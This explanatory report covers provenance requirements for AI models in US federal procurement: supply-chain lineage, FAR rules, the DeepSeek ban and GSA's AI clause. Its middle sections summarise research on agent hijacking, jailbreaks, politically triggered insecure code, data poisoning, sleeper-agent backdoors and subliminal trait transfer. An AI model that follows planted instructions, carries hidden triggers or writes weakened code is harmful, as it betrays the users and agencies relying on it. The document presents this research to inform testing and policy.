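# Provenance requirements for AI models and components in government procurement

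## What is in an AI system, and how does a government ask where it came from?

Provenance is the documented history of who made a product, what it was made from, and who has held or changed it since. A provenance requirement either makes sellers account for where a product came from before a government will buy it, or bans the government from buying products from particular sources. United States federal agencies have for years applied such rules to telephone equipment, security cameras, drones and antivirus software. Legislators and procurement officials in the US and elsewhere are now extending them to AI models (trained programs that read and write text, among other things), to models that one company builds from another's, and to the chips inside AI products.

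The company that sells an AI product has usually made only a small part of it, and may not know who made the rest. Suppose a contractor in Virginia sells a federal agency a document assistant that summarises the case files staff upload and answers questions about them.

### From base model to chip

The assistant began as a base model, meaning a model whose weights another developer takes as a starting point. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; they sit in a file, which anyone who holds it can copy, alter and pass on. In the example, a laboratory abroad trained the base model from scratch on a very large body of text, a stage known as pretraining. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, note that pretraining costs more than any other kind of training and that few organisations attempt it, so most developers start from somebody else's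 result. The laboratory published its weights online. An agency official who knew to look could find the model's name, its licence and its model card, a descriptive page that the makers post beside the file. The training data would probably stay out of sight. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, observe that many of the largest commercial models come from developers who treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. (Lineage is the part of a model's provenance that records which earlier models it came from.)

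A second company downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them, training the model further on a smaller collection of official forms and letters. Fine-tuning can change every weight, or it can leave the original weights unchanged and add a small separate file, called an adapter, that works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. The company then uploaded its version, under a name it chose, to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The site has a field for stating the base model, which the company left blank. According to *modelDNA* (2026), a technical report on tracing model ancestry, Hugging Face held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and the field was optional, unverified and often missing.

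The contractor wanted a model that would run on cheaper machines, so it took a quantised copy that a volunteer had posted. Quantisation stores each weight at lower numerical precision, which shrinks the file and speeds up the model but sometimes makes it less accurate. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that such a copy often keeps the original's name although it is a different file with different numerical behaviour. The agency could not tell from the name that someone other than the original developer had changed the model.

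The contractor put ordinary software around the model: a search tool that finds relevant passages in the agency's files, standing instructions for the model, and filters that block certain outputs. People the contractor doesn't know wrote most of this code too. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects and found that those projects pull in 11,508 further packages. The total came to about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four inherited lines for each line in the original projects. Their system covers data collection and training as well as delivery, so a single document assistant would depend on rather less code.

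The contractor rents servers from a cloud company, and agency staff use the assistant through a browser. At this layer, a new setting can send the agency's questions to a different model without changing any model file. The cloud company bought the processors in the layer below from a chip designer, and a separate manufacturer may have made them. The agency sees a web page, answers, and a contract that names the contractor.

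The contractor could also have built the assistant without holding any weights. Some developers publish open weights, which users can download and run themselves. Others offer only API (application programming interface) access, keeping the weights on their own servers, receiving text over the internet and sending back replies. This difference matters for provenance because a downloaded file stays the same until its holder changes it, whereas an API provider can replace the model without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus recall a widely cited test in which the accuracy of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers had no public record of changes and no older version to go back to.

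Two further techniques complicate a model's lineage. Merging combines the weights of several trained models, for instance by averaging them, so the resulting model has several parents. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". No weights pass between the two, and someone with only API access to the teacher can do it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, used a working definition that counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then adds training, quantisation or merging, but not if it only shares an architecture or code. A distilled student is not derived under that definition, though Cesarano and Monperrus treat the teacher as one of its parents.

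Even professionals may not know what their AI models are built on. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 programmers who build applications with them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the programmers had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. Around four in ten of each group named undocumented base models as an obstacle. To verify a base model, they mostly consulted tags, model cards, publications and the maker's reputation; 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of programmers audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. The percentages are rough because only about 7% of the publishers and 5% of the programmers invited took part, but people who volunteer for a long questionnaire about model documentation are unlikely to be careless about it.

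### Four questions in one word

An official who asks where the document assistant came from may want to know who developed it, what its makers derived it from, whether anybody altered it on the way to the buyer, or who controls it now.

For the assistant, these questions have different answers. The fine-tuning company developed the model that the contractor chose, and that model descends from the foreign laboratory's. The volunteer altered it by quantising it and may have made other changes. The laboratory cannot change or switch off a copy that runs on a rented server in Virginia. If the contractor had used the laboratory's API instead, the laboratory would keep control of the model and would receive the agency's text. The exposure is quite different in the two cases, even though the developer and the ancestry are equally foreign in both.

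Friedman and Leiserson propose a record for AI models that keeps these matters separate, with entries for the model's origin (the organisation that created, trained or published it), its lineage, an integrity reference, and the supplier from whom the user obtained it. The supplier entry comes closest to identifying who controls the model, but a supplier may have no control, as with the volunteer, who has had no power over the file since supplying it. Elsewhere in the memo they recommend that a company also track its exposure to foreign ownership, control and influence.

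An integrity reference is usually a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes. If the contractor's hash matches the one the volunteer published, the contractor has the volunteer's file. The hash does not show whether the volunteer quantised the fine-tuned model faithfully. A sceptic cannot settle the point about the original training by repeating it either, because, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

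Alteration is also a danger that has little to do with nationality. In February 2024, according to the same paper, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any computer that loaded them. The federal government's *FAR Overhaul* text on supply chain security nonetheless has a single list of "supply chain risk information", which includes both foreign control over a supplier and the authenticity and integrity of the product.

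### How a federal agency buys

That text is part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for purchases by US federal agencies. An agency that wants a document assistant issues a solicitation, which describes the need and invites offers. A contracting officer, who has authority to commit the government, handles the offers and signs the contract. The solicitation contains provisions, which apply to companies making offers, and the contract contains clauses, which bind the winner while the work lasts.

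A representation is a formal statement that a company makes to the buyer. A company makes the representation about banned suppliers by submitting its offer. In the model text reproduced by the Department of Energy (2026), the company represents, after "a reasonable inquiry", that it will not provide certain Chinese telecommunications equipment and does not use it. The inquiry covers information the company already has and need not include an internal or external audit. A company that cannot make the representation must disclose the product, including its brand, model number, producer, and the facilities responsible for its design, fabrication, assembly, packaging and testing. These details suit hardware such as a router, but it is hard to know what a contractor would enter as the fabrication facility of a quantised language model.

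After such a disclosure, the contracting officer may seek a waiver (official permission to buy despite the prohibition) or award the contract to a competitor who doesn't need one. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), for example, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence can order agencies to exclude a named source or product. An agency that wants a waiver must write to the official who issued the order, giving a compelling justification and any measures that would reduce the risk.

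The agency has a contract only with the company in Virginia. To impose requirements on the firms behind it, procurement lawyers use a flow-down, a term that the main contractor must write into its agreements with its suppliers. This works for the cloud company, which the contractor pays and can bargain with, but much less well for the volunteer and the foreign laboratory, who published files for anyone to download and have probably never heard of the contractor. The exclusion rules define a "source" as a supplier at any tier, so a prohibition can cover a distant developer even if no chain of contracts connects it to the agency.

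Some of the FAR's basic terms also fit AI awkwardly. The *FAR Overhaul* defines a component as an item "supplied to the Government" as part of something else, and computer software as programs made up of instructions, together with their source code and design details. A lawyer could arguably contest whether model weights are software, because they are learned numbers, and whether they are components, because in a hosted product they never leave the cloud company's servers. Some security rules exempt commercially available off-the-shelf items, which must reach the government in the same form in which the public buys them. A version of the assistant that the contractor fine-tuned specially for the agency would not qualify.

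The FAR is being rewritten. Agencies first adopted the new text through class deviations, which are authorised departures from the existing regulation, and many already use it in solicitations and contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. Formal rulemaking began on 23 June 2026 with the first of three batches of proposed rules announced by the White House budget office, OMB (2026). This batch would gather the scattered supply chain prohibitions into one clause. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard of inquiry and the reporting duties have so far varied by prohibition. The proposal would apply the reasonable inquiry standard, which requires no audit, to all of them and give contractors 72 hours to report a violation. The proposed rules gave no date for the final ones.

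A representation has force largely because of the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and a false representation that wins a contract can make later invoices false claims too. The Act treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, but it does not punish honest mistakes. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that the year's total was the highest in the Act's history. Over $5.7 billion of it concerned health care, leaving roughly $1.1 billion for everything else. Cybersecurity cases, in which contractors misstated how well they protected government data, are perhaps the most similar to a case about a false statement of a model's origin. Mondaq's *DOJ Reports Highest Ever False Claims Act Recoveries in FY 2025*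 reports nine cybersecurity settlements worth more than $52 million.

Many of these cases start with insiders. The Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and typically keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 such suits in fiscal 2025. An engineer who remembers which base model the fine-tuning company used could provide evidence that a contracting officer lacks.

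### Disclosure and exclusion

Governments address provenance through disclosure and exclusion. Disclosure rules require a supplier to list what is in a product. The established form is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a piece of software's components. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models and datasets, and a hardware bill of materials (HBOM) covers physical parts, including chips. Exclusion rules forbid products from particular sources and require the supplier to represent that its offer contains no such products.

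The FAR now excludes, among others, TikTok, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, certain foreign drones, and telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. No exclusion is specific to AI models, although a FASCSA order can name any information technology source or product, including software. The exclusions differ in how far they reach into a product's components. The Kaspersky ban covers any product with components that use software the company wholly or partly developed. The ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment applies when the equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of a system, meaning one the system needs to work properly. Anyone drafting an exclusion for AI models also has to decide how far it reaches, which is harder for derived models.

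Disclosure gives the buyer a list and leaves it to decide which entries are alarming. It can also conflict with trade secrecy, and Friedman and Leiserson expect the entries on origin and lineage to be missing most often for the most widely used models. They propose that suppliers record each gap as a "known unknown". They also describe a lighter duty, under which a contractor keeps its own inventory and uses it to answer the government's questions, but they concede that such vague requirements may give companies too little reason to collect the data.

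An exclusion is easier to administer than a disclosure rule because the supplier answers yes or no, but the answer can be no more reliable than the supplier's records. Suppose Congress barred the foreign laboratory's products. The contractor in Virginia would search its files and find a repository name that the fine-tuning company made up and an empty field for the base model. If nothing else it had pointed to the laboratory, the contractor could represent in good faith that the document assistant contained none of the laboratory's work. A disclosure rule with an entry for lineage would require the contractor to write "unknown", and the contracting officer would at least see that there was something to ask about.

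## Does a model's origin say anything about how it behaves?

A rule that excludes AI models by origin is justified only if origin helps the buyer judge how dangerous they are to use. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) argued in a joint report that it does. Their chairmen write that a company adopting a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it", and that those developers increasingly answer to Beijing.

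The committees' case combines three risks. A service run from abroad may collect whatever its users type. The model itself may have slanted or hidden behaviour wherever it runs. A customer that depends on a foreign supplier may lose access or face new terms. An agency can address one of these risks without reducing the others.

### What changes when the buyer hosts the model

The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. This finding concerns DeepSeek's own service. If the contractor in Virginia runs DeepSeek's published weights on a rented American server, DeepSeek receives none of the agency's questions unless the contractor's other software passes them on.

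According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a news agency's account of the joint report, Airbnb already runs customised versions of Qwen, models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The committees accept that hosting the models in the United States makes users' data much less likely to go directly to China.

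Hosting also changes the risk of dependence, though less completely. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions, but it may lose access to those versions. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

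The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told the committees, IANS reports, that it could end most of its uses almost immediately but would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. Replacing that model would take just as long whether Washington banned it or Beijing withdrew it. An agency that reaches a closed American model through an API has no copy of the model to fall back on, so this risk depends on hosting and contract terms at least as much as on nationality. A foreign model adds the risk that another government could order the cut-off.

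Moving a model from a server in Hangzhou to one in Virginia doesn't change the behaviour that training has put into its weights. A buyer who hosts a model may even lose some protection, because developers often add filters to their own services that they don't publish with the weights.

### What government testers found

Much of the public evidence on how models behave comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

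The widest gaps were in security. An AI agent is a model that acts for its user, for example by reading email or running programs. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Those details would go to whoever planted the instructions, regardless of the developer's country, and hosting the model domestically would not prevent this.

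CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This should worry a company with a public chatbot more than an agency whose staff are the only users.

CAISI produced these figures on a political assignment from the White House, whose AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. In CAISI's announcement, the Commerce Secretary concludes that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The assignment is no reason to doubt the measurements, but they aren't enough to support that conclusion. They compare one Chinese company's models with those of two American companies, so they can't separate the effect of nationality from the effect of how much each company invested in security.

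A later test of a model from another Chinese developer helps to separate them. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), testers collected 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used whichever worked best against each model. They set four malicious tasks and hid the instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

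Part of the remaining gap comes from a difference in set-up. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' system-level safeguards on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models with none added, as a buyer hosting them would run them. This fairly reflects the buyer's choice but is a poor measure of the effect of nationality. Resistance to hijacking seems to depend on developer practice, and a ban on Chinese models would have treated R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 alike.

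Political slant is different because the developer's government influences it directly. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that DeepSeek covertly alters results to match CCP propaganda, as Chinese law requires. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models it tested. The level was still fairly low. DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

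In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test used a larger set of questions than September's, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The testers asked each question in four languages and calculated the average share of CCP talking points that the model's answers supported. The average was about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528's, but 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic.

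Of the differences CAISI measured, this difference is the most likely to be an effect of national origin. It appears in models from separate companies, a law would explain it, and it is strongest in Chinese, the language those companies' home censors read. It would be a real problem for an agency that uses a document assistant to summarise Chinese news, but an agency that uses the same assistant to summarise English benefit claims would rarely encounter it.

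More recent evaluations don't update these figures. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April for capability and cost. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July, covers the model's skill at cyberattacks and whether its safeguards prevent them. Neither has results for hijacking or slant. They help a government judge how strong a rival's models are, rather than whether an agency can safely use one.

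### Political words in a coding task

A reader who knows the subject can spot a slanted answer about Taiwan. In November 2025 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported behavior in DeepSeek-R1 that is harder to notice. Its researchers asked the model to write code and added details irrelevant to the task, such as who the code was for.

TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* describes 30,250 tests, with five runs of each combination of 50 coding tasks and 121 configurations of added words. The researchers scored each piece of code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). With no trigger words, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases, according to The Hacker News (2025). When the researchers told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%.

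CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes the rise as almost 50%. The published percentages give a rise of 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. The total implies that each configuration covered every task five times, yielding 250 programs. If so, 68 of them (27.2%) were vulnerable, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 configurations, a few would land several points above the baseline by chance. Still, CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several of them, and the ones it names concern Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Those subjects would be unlikely to stand out by chance. SecurityBrief UK adds that the researchers did not see the same pattern in the Western models they tested, and that R1 refused to write the code about 45% of the time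 in some of the sensitive tests.

VentureBeat takes the result as evidence that the censorship is in the model's weights rather than an outside filter, so hosting the model domestically would not remove it. VentureBeat also claims that DeepSeek is "weaponizing" Chinese regulation, but the data don't establish intent. Training the model to treat certain subjects as forbidden may have unintentionally damaged its work on anything that mentions them. Whether or not the insecure code was intended, it probably stems from the model's national origin, since a developer outside China would have had little reason to train a model that way. But CrowdStrike tested only one Chinese model, and we don't know whether others have the same fault.

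The practical risk depends on the buyer. Few American agencies would need software for a Tibetan power station, but a refugee office might ask for a web form for Uyghur applicants, and its staff would not think to check the code more carefully because the request mentioned Uyghurs.

### Poisoned data and inherited traits

A behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue can also be planted deliberately. It is then called a backdoor, and the cue is its trigger. One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data by slipping in documents that teach the model to respond to the trigger.

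*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model at every size tested. The team trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

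The main experiments used a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, and today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could plant something subtle in one of them. But if the number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow, a developer's nationality is a weaker guide to its model's safety. Developers everywhere train on text from the public internet, where anyone can publish, so a foreign intelligence service could try to poison an American model without the developer's knowledge. Protection depends on the developer's care in selecting and filtering its data, which is a matter of practice rather than origin.

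A model's lineage matters because a backdoor in the weights can survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code in ordinary circumstances and exploitable code in response to a trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. One method, which trained the models on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made some of them better at recognising the real trigger and so at hiding the backdoor. A contractor therefore has no reason to expect that fine-tuning a base model on government forms will remove a backdoor.

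Traits can also pass between models through data that appears unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and over 60% afterwards. When earlier training had made the teacher malicious, its student began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

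The transfer generally worked only if teacher and student shared a base model. The researchers offer a mathematical reason, which assumes that both start from the same weights and that the teacher has moved a small distance from them. When the student then takes a small training step towards imitating the teacher, on any material, the step cannot move it away from what the teacher learned and will usually move it closer. There is no such guarantee for a student with different starting weights.

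This effect comes from lineage and has nothing to do with national origin, so two descendants of an American base model would show the same effect. A record that traces only weights would not show where the trait came from. It would list the base model, which supplied the student's weights but had no unusual preference for owls, and omit the teacher, which passed on the trait.

### Testing behaviour or checking origin

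Much of this evidence favours testing models over judging them by nationality. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks that hijacked DeepSeek's agents, and poisoned documents could reach a developer in California as easily as one in Beijing. A buyer concerned about hijacking can test for it directly, and will learn more from the result than from where the developer is based. *Hawkish AI?*, a study of DeepSeek's foreign-policy biases from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends that national security organisations evaluate models continuously, fine-tune them on expert-selected material, and build benchmarks around realistic scenarios. All three measures would suit a model from any country.

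The buyer would need independent tests, since developers choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, included some that are not public, and found V4 Pro level with a model about eight months old. The federal government has begun to set up such testing. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, the General Services Administration's platform for offering AI models to other agencies.

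The main argument against relying on tests is that they only sample a model's behaviour, so a behaviour with a rare trigger may never turn up. The joint House report warns in its findings of differences that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". If testers ran 30,250 independent prompts, as many as CrowdStrike ran, and saw no failures, they could be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about one in 10,000 prompts of that kind. At Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day, a failure rate just below that limit would still mean about eight failures daily.

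The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones that cause the failure. Someone who plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to type. There are about 209 billion possible strings of eight letters, and a model that responds badly to one of them would pass any realistic test. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI under its current name, lists backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems among the things the office is to assess.

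Checking a model's origin doesn't reveal a backdoor either, but it gives the buyer a reason to think one more or less likely. An outsider who wants to poison a model has to get documents past the developer's filters, whereas the developer can train in a backdoor directly, and a government with power over the developer may be able to force it to do so. None of the evaluations described above reports a deliberately planted backdoor in a Chinese model. The case for exclusion therefore rests on opportunity and motive, and it is stronger for a model that helps to run a power grid than for one that summarises public comments on a parking scheme. Governments that have passed laws based on these concerns have not always made that distinction.

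Knowing a model's origin also helps testers decide what to test, whether or not a ban applies. CrowdStrike put Tibet and Falun Gong into coding prompts because it knew that R1 was Chinese and what Chinese censors object to. Without that knowledge, it would have had little reason to try either topic. Buyers of Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Anysphere sold under its own name, had similarly little reason to run such tests. IANS reports that the model's Chinese base, from Moonshot AI, became public knowledge only after an independent developer identified it.

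## What do governments now require about the origin of AI models?

In December 2025 the US Congress barred the Defense Department and its contractors from using AI developed by DeepSeek, under section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. Civilian agencies have a general instruction to prefer American AI and, since October 2026, a contract clause with requirements on foreign control. Officials can also exclude a particular supplier as a supply chain risk, as the Pentagon did in 2026 with Anthropic, an American developer.

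### A ban on one developer

Section 1532 covers any AI that DeepSeek developed and any "successor" to it. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the ban also covers AI from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds at least a 20% stake. A contractor may be able to look up a shareholding, but it would struggle to find out whether High Flyer had "supported" a company, because the law sets no threshold for support.

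The Secretary of Defense had 30 days from enactment to require the removal of this AI from the department's systems and devices. By the same deadline, contractors had to stop using it "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. The ban depends on who developed the model, so it covers DeepSeek's weights on a rented server in Virginia as well as its app on a soldier's phone. Congress therefore did not account for how hosting affects the risk of data reaching China.

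The contractor ban also applies when the department receives no AI. It covers an engineer who uses DeepSeek to draft a maintenance manual for the navy, because the engineer is using DeepSeek to perform the contract. The same engineer may still use DeepSeek on a manual for a commercial airline, which the ban does not cover.

Congress treated other Chinese developers less strictly. It defined a "covered artificial intelligence company" as one that provides AI models or applications and meets any of three conditions. The first is that the company is based in a covered nation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The second is that such a nation owns, controls or influences the company without adequate safeguards. The third is that it appears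 on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the government's lists of foreign parties under trade restrictions. The Consolidated Screening List includes companies in many countries, so a developer in a friendly country could be covered.

For these companies, the law required the Secretary only to consider issuing guidance against products he determines pose a risk. If he issues guidance against a product, contractors must stop using it. These rules cover Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi because both companies are Chinese. The Congressional Research Service describes section 1532 as prohibiting systems from covered nations, which is broader than the text. A contractor relying on that summary would remove Qwen before the law required it.

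The Secretary can waive either prohibition case by case, for scientific research, for testing and analysis needed for national security, for counterterrorism and other operations, or for "mission critical functions". He must then take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk. The research and testing exceptions are sensible, since government evaluators need to run a model to evaluate it. The "mission critical" exception could cover much more, and the section does not require him to publish the waivers.

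Section 1532 also lacks most of the provisions that make a procurement ban work. It does not require suppliers to make a representation, define how thoroughly they must search, require them to report what they find, or make them pass these requirements on to subcontractors. The department would have to add these provisions in a contract clause. The section also leaves unclear whether a model that another company fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights counts as "developed" by DeepSeek. It gives a clear instruction to a contractor who knows that its document assistant runs on DeepSeek, but none to a contractor who finds the field for the base model empty.

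Section 6604 of the same act directs the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines requiring the removal of DeepSeek and its successors from the intelligence agencies' own systems and related ones, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The act also includes security measures beyond restrictions on origin. Section 1512 orders a security policy for the Defense Department's AI that addresses poisoned data, jailbreaks and counterfeit parts. Section 1513 orders security requirements for procurement, and section 1533 sets up a team to develop a framework for assessing models, including how to test them. The department could use these measures to catch a dangerous model from any country, but it had to develop them first, whereas it could start deleting DeepSeek immediately.

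The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would extend the exclusion of foreign models to the whole federal government. It would require the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency committee, to publish and update a list of AI developed by foreign adversaries. Agencies could not buy or use AI on the list without an exception. A public list would spare each contractor from researching who owns which developer. It would help less with models that someone has downloaded, altered and renamed, unless the council traced those too.

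### From a preference to a contract clause

In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to maximise their use of AI developed and produced in the United States. This is a preference, so an agency can still buy a foreign model when the law allows and the model suits the job better.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, tried to go much further. On 6 March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft adopted the memorandum's definition of American AI systems, those "developed and produced in the United States", and required contractors to use only these. It prohibited foreign systems, "including any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

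Contractors would have found this requirement very hard to meet. GSA did not define an AI component or state which stages of a model's creation count as development and production. An American company that trained its model partly at a laboratory in London might not have met the definition, even though it controlled the model. The requirement excluded French and Canadian models as well as Chinese ones. The contractor in Virginia would have had to drop the foreign base model and probably the volunteer's quantised copy as well, since it could not show that the volunteer was American. If the open-source code around the model also counted as AI components, few products on the market could have complied.

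The disclosure requirement was much weaker than the prohibition. Contractors had to name every AI system they used to perform the contract, but not the models those systems were derived from. They also had to state whether they had modified a system to comply with any framework other than the US federal government's, presumably including the European Union's AI Act. The list was due within 30 days after the award unless the contracting officer requested it earlier, so an agency could choose a winner before learning which models it was buying.

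*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that industry attacked the draft, partly for its ban on foreign components. On 17 June GSA published a revision that focused more on who controlled a model than on where each part came from. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) says the criteria included a controlling entity incorporated in the United States and freedom from foreign compulsion, with some allowance for incidental foreign components. These criteria are better if the concern is that Beijing could give a developer orders. They would also be easier to check, because a company's place of incorporation is a public record, unlike where each engineer worked.

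The June draft had stricter flow-down rules, under which its requirements had to pass through the whole supply chain of a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text. Letson and colleagues note that this included developers and service providers with no part in the main contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate or use models they do not control. PSC (2026), a council of government contractors, welcomed the move to judge foreign ownership by risk, but called the flow-down to developers of open-weight models unworkable. ACT (2026), which represents app makers, wanted GSA to exempt open-source and open-weight developers who host no services, and to replace what it considered absolute language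 on foreign components.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had similar complaints, objecting to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. All these groups are sellers or represent them, so they have an interest in lighter duties. But they were right about the practical problem, because a flow-down clause cannot bind a laboratory that has no contract with anyone in the chain.

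GSA released its final wording at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes it as a class deviation. The clause took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it sooner. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, for which it has given no dates.

GSA's final clause applies when the government buys an LLM product that handles its data. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. An engineer who used DeepSeek to work on a navy manual would violate section 1532, but GSA's clause usually would not cover the same use for a civilian agency.

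GSA also narrowed which subcontractors the clause covers. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause now applies to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate an LLM processing government data. A firm counts as a subcontractor only if it handles the data itself. Will reports that Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued for this over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". His principle works well for the risk of leaks but badly for a backdoor or a political slant, which a developer can train into a model without seeing the government's data.

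GSA distinguished between fully open and open-weight models in its requirements on origin and foreign control. A "fully open model" is one whose developer has published its architecture, weights, code and training data. An "open-weight model" has public weights but comes without the corresponding training code and data. Contractors need not pass the origin requirements down for fully open models or ordinary open-source software components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

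The distinction is reasonable because a buyer who can inspect the training data has less need to trust the people who collected it, although nobody could read all of it. But most of the well-known Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, come without their training data, so they do not benefit from the distinction. It is unclear how the flow-down would work for them. A laboratory that posted its weights online and never handles the agency's data does not seem to meet the definition of a subcontractor, so the contractor who downloaded the weights would probably have to answer for their origin alone.

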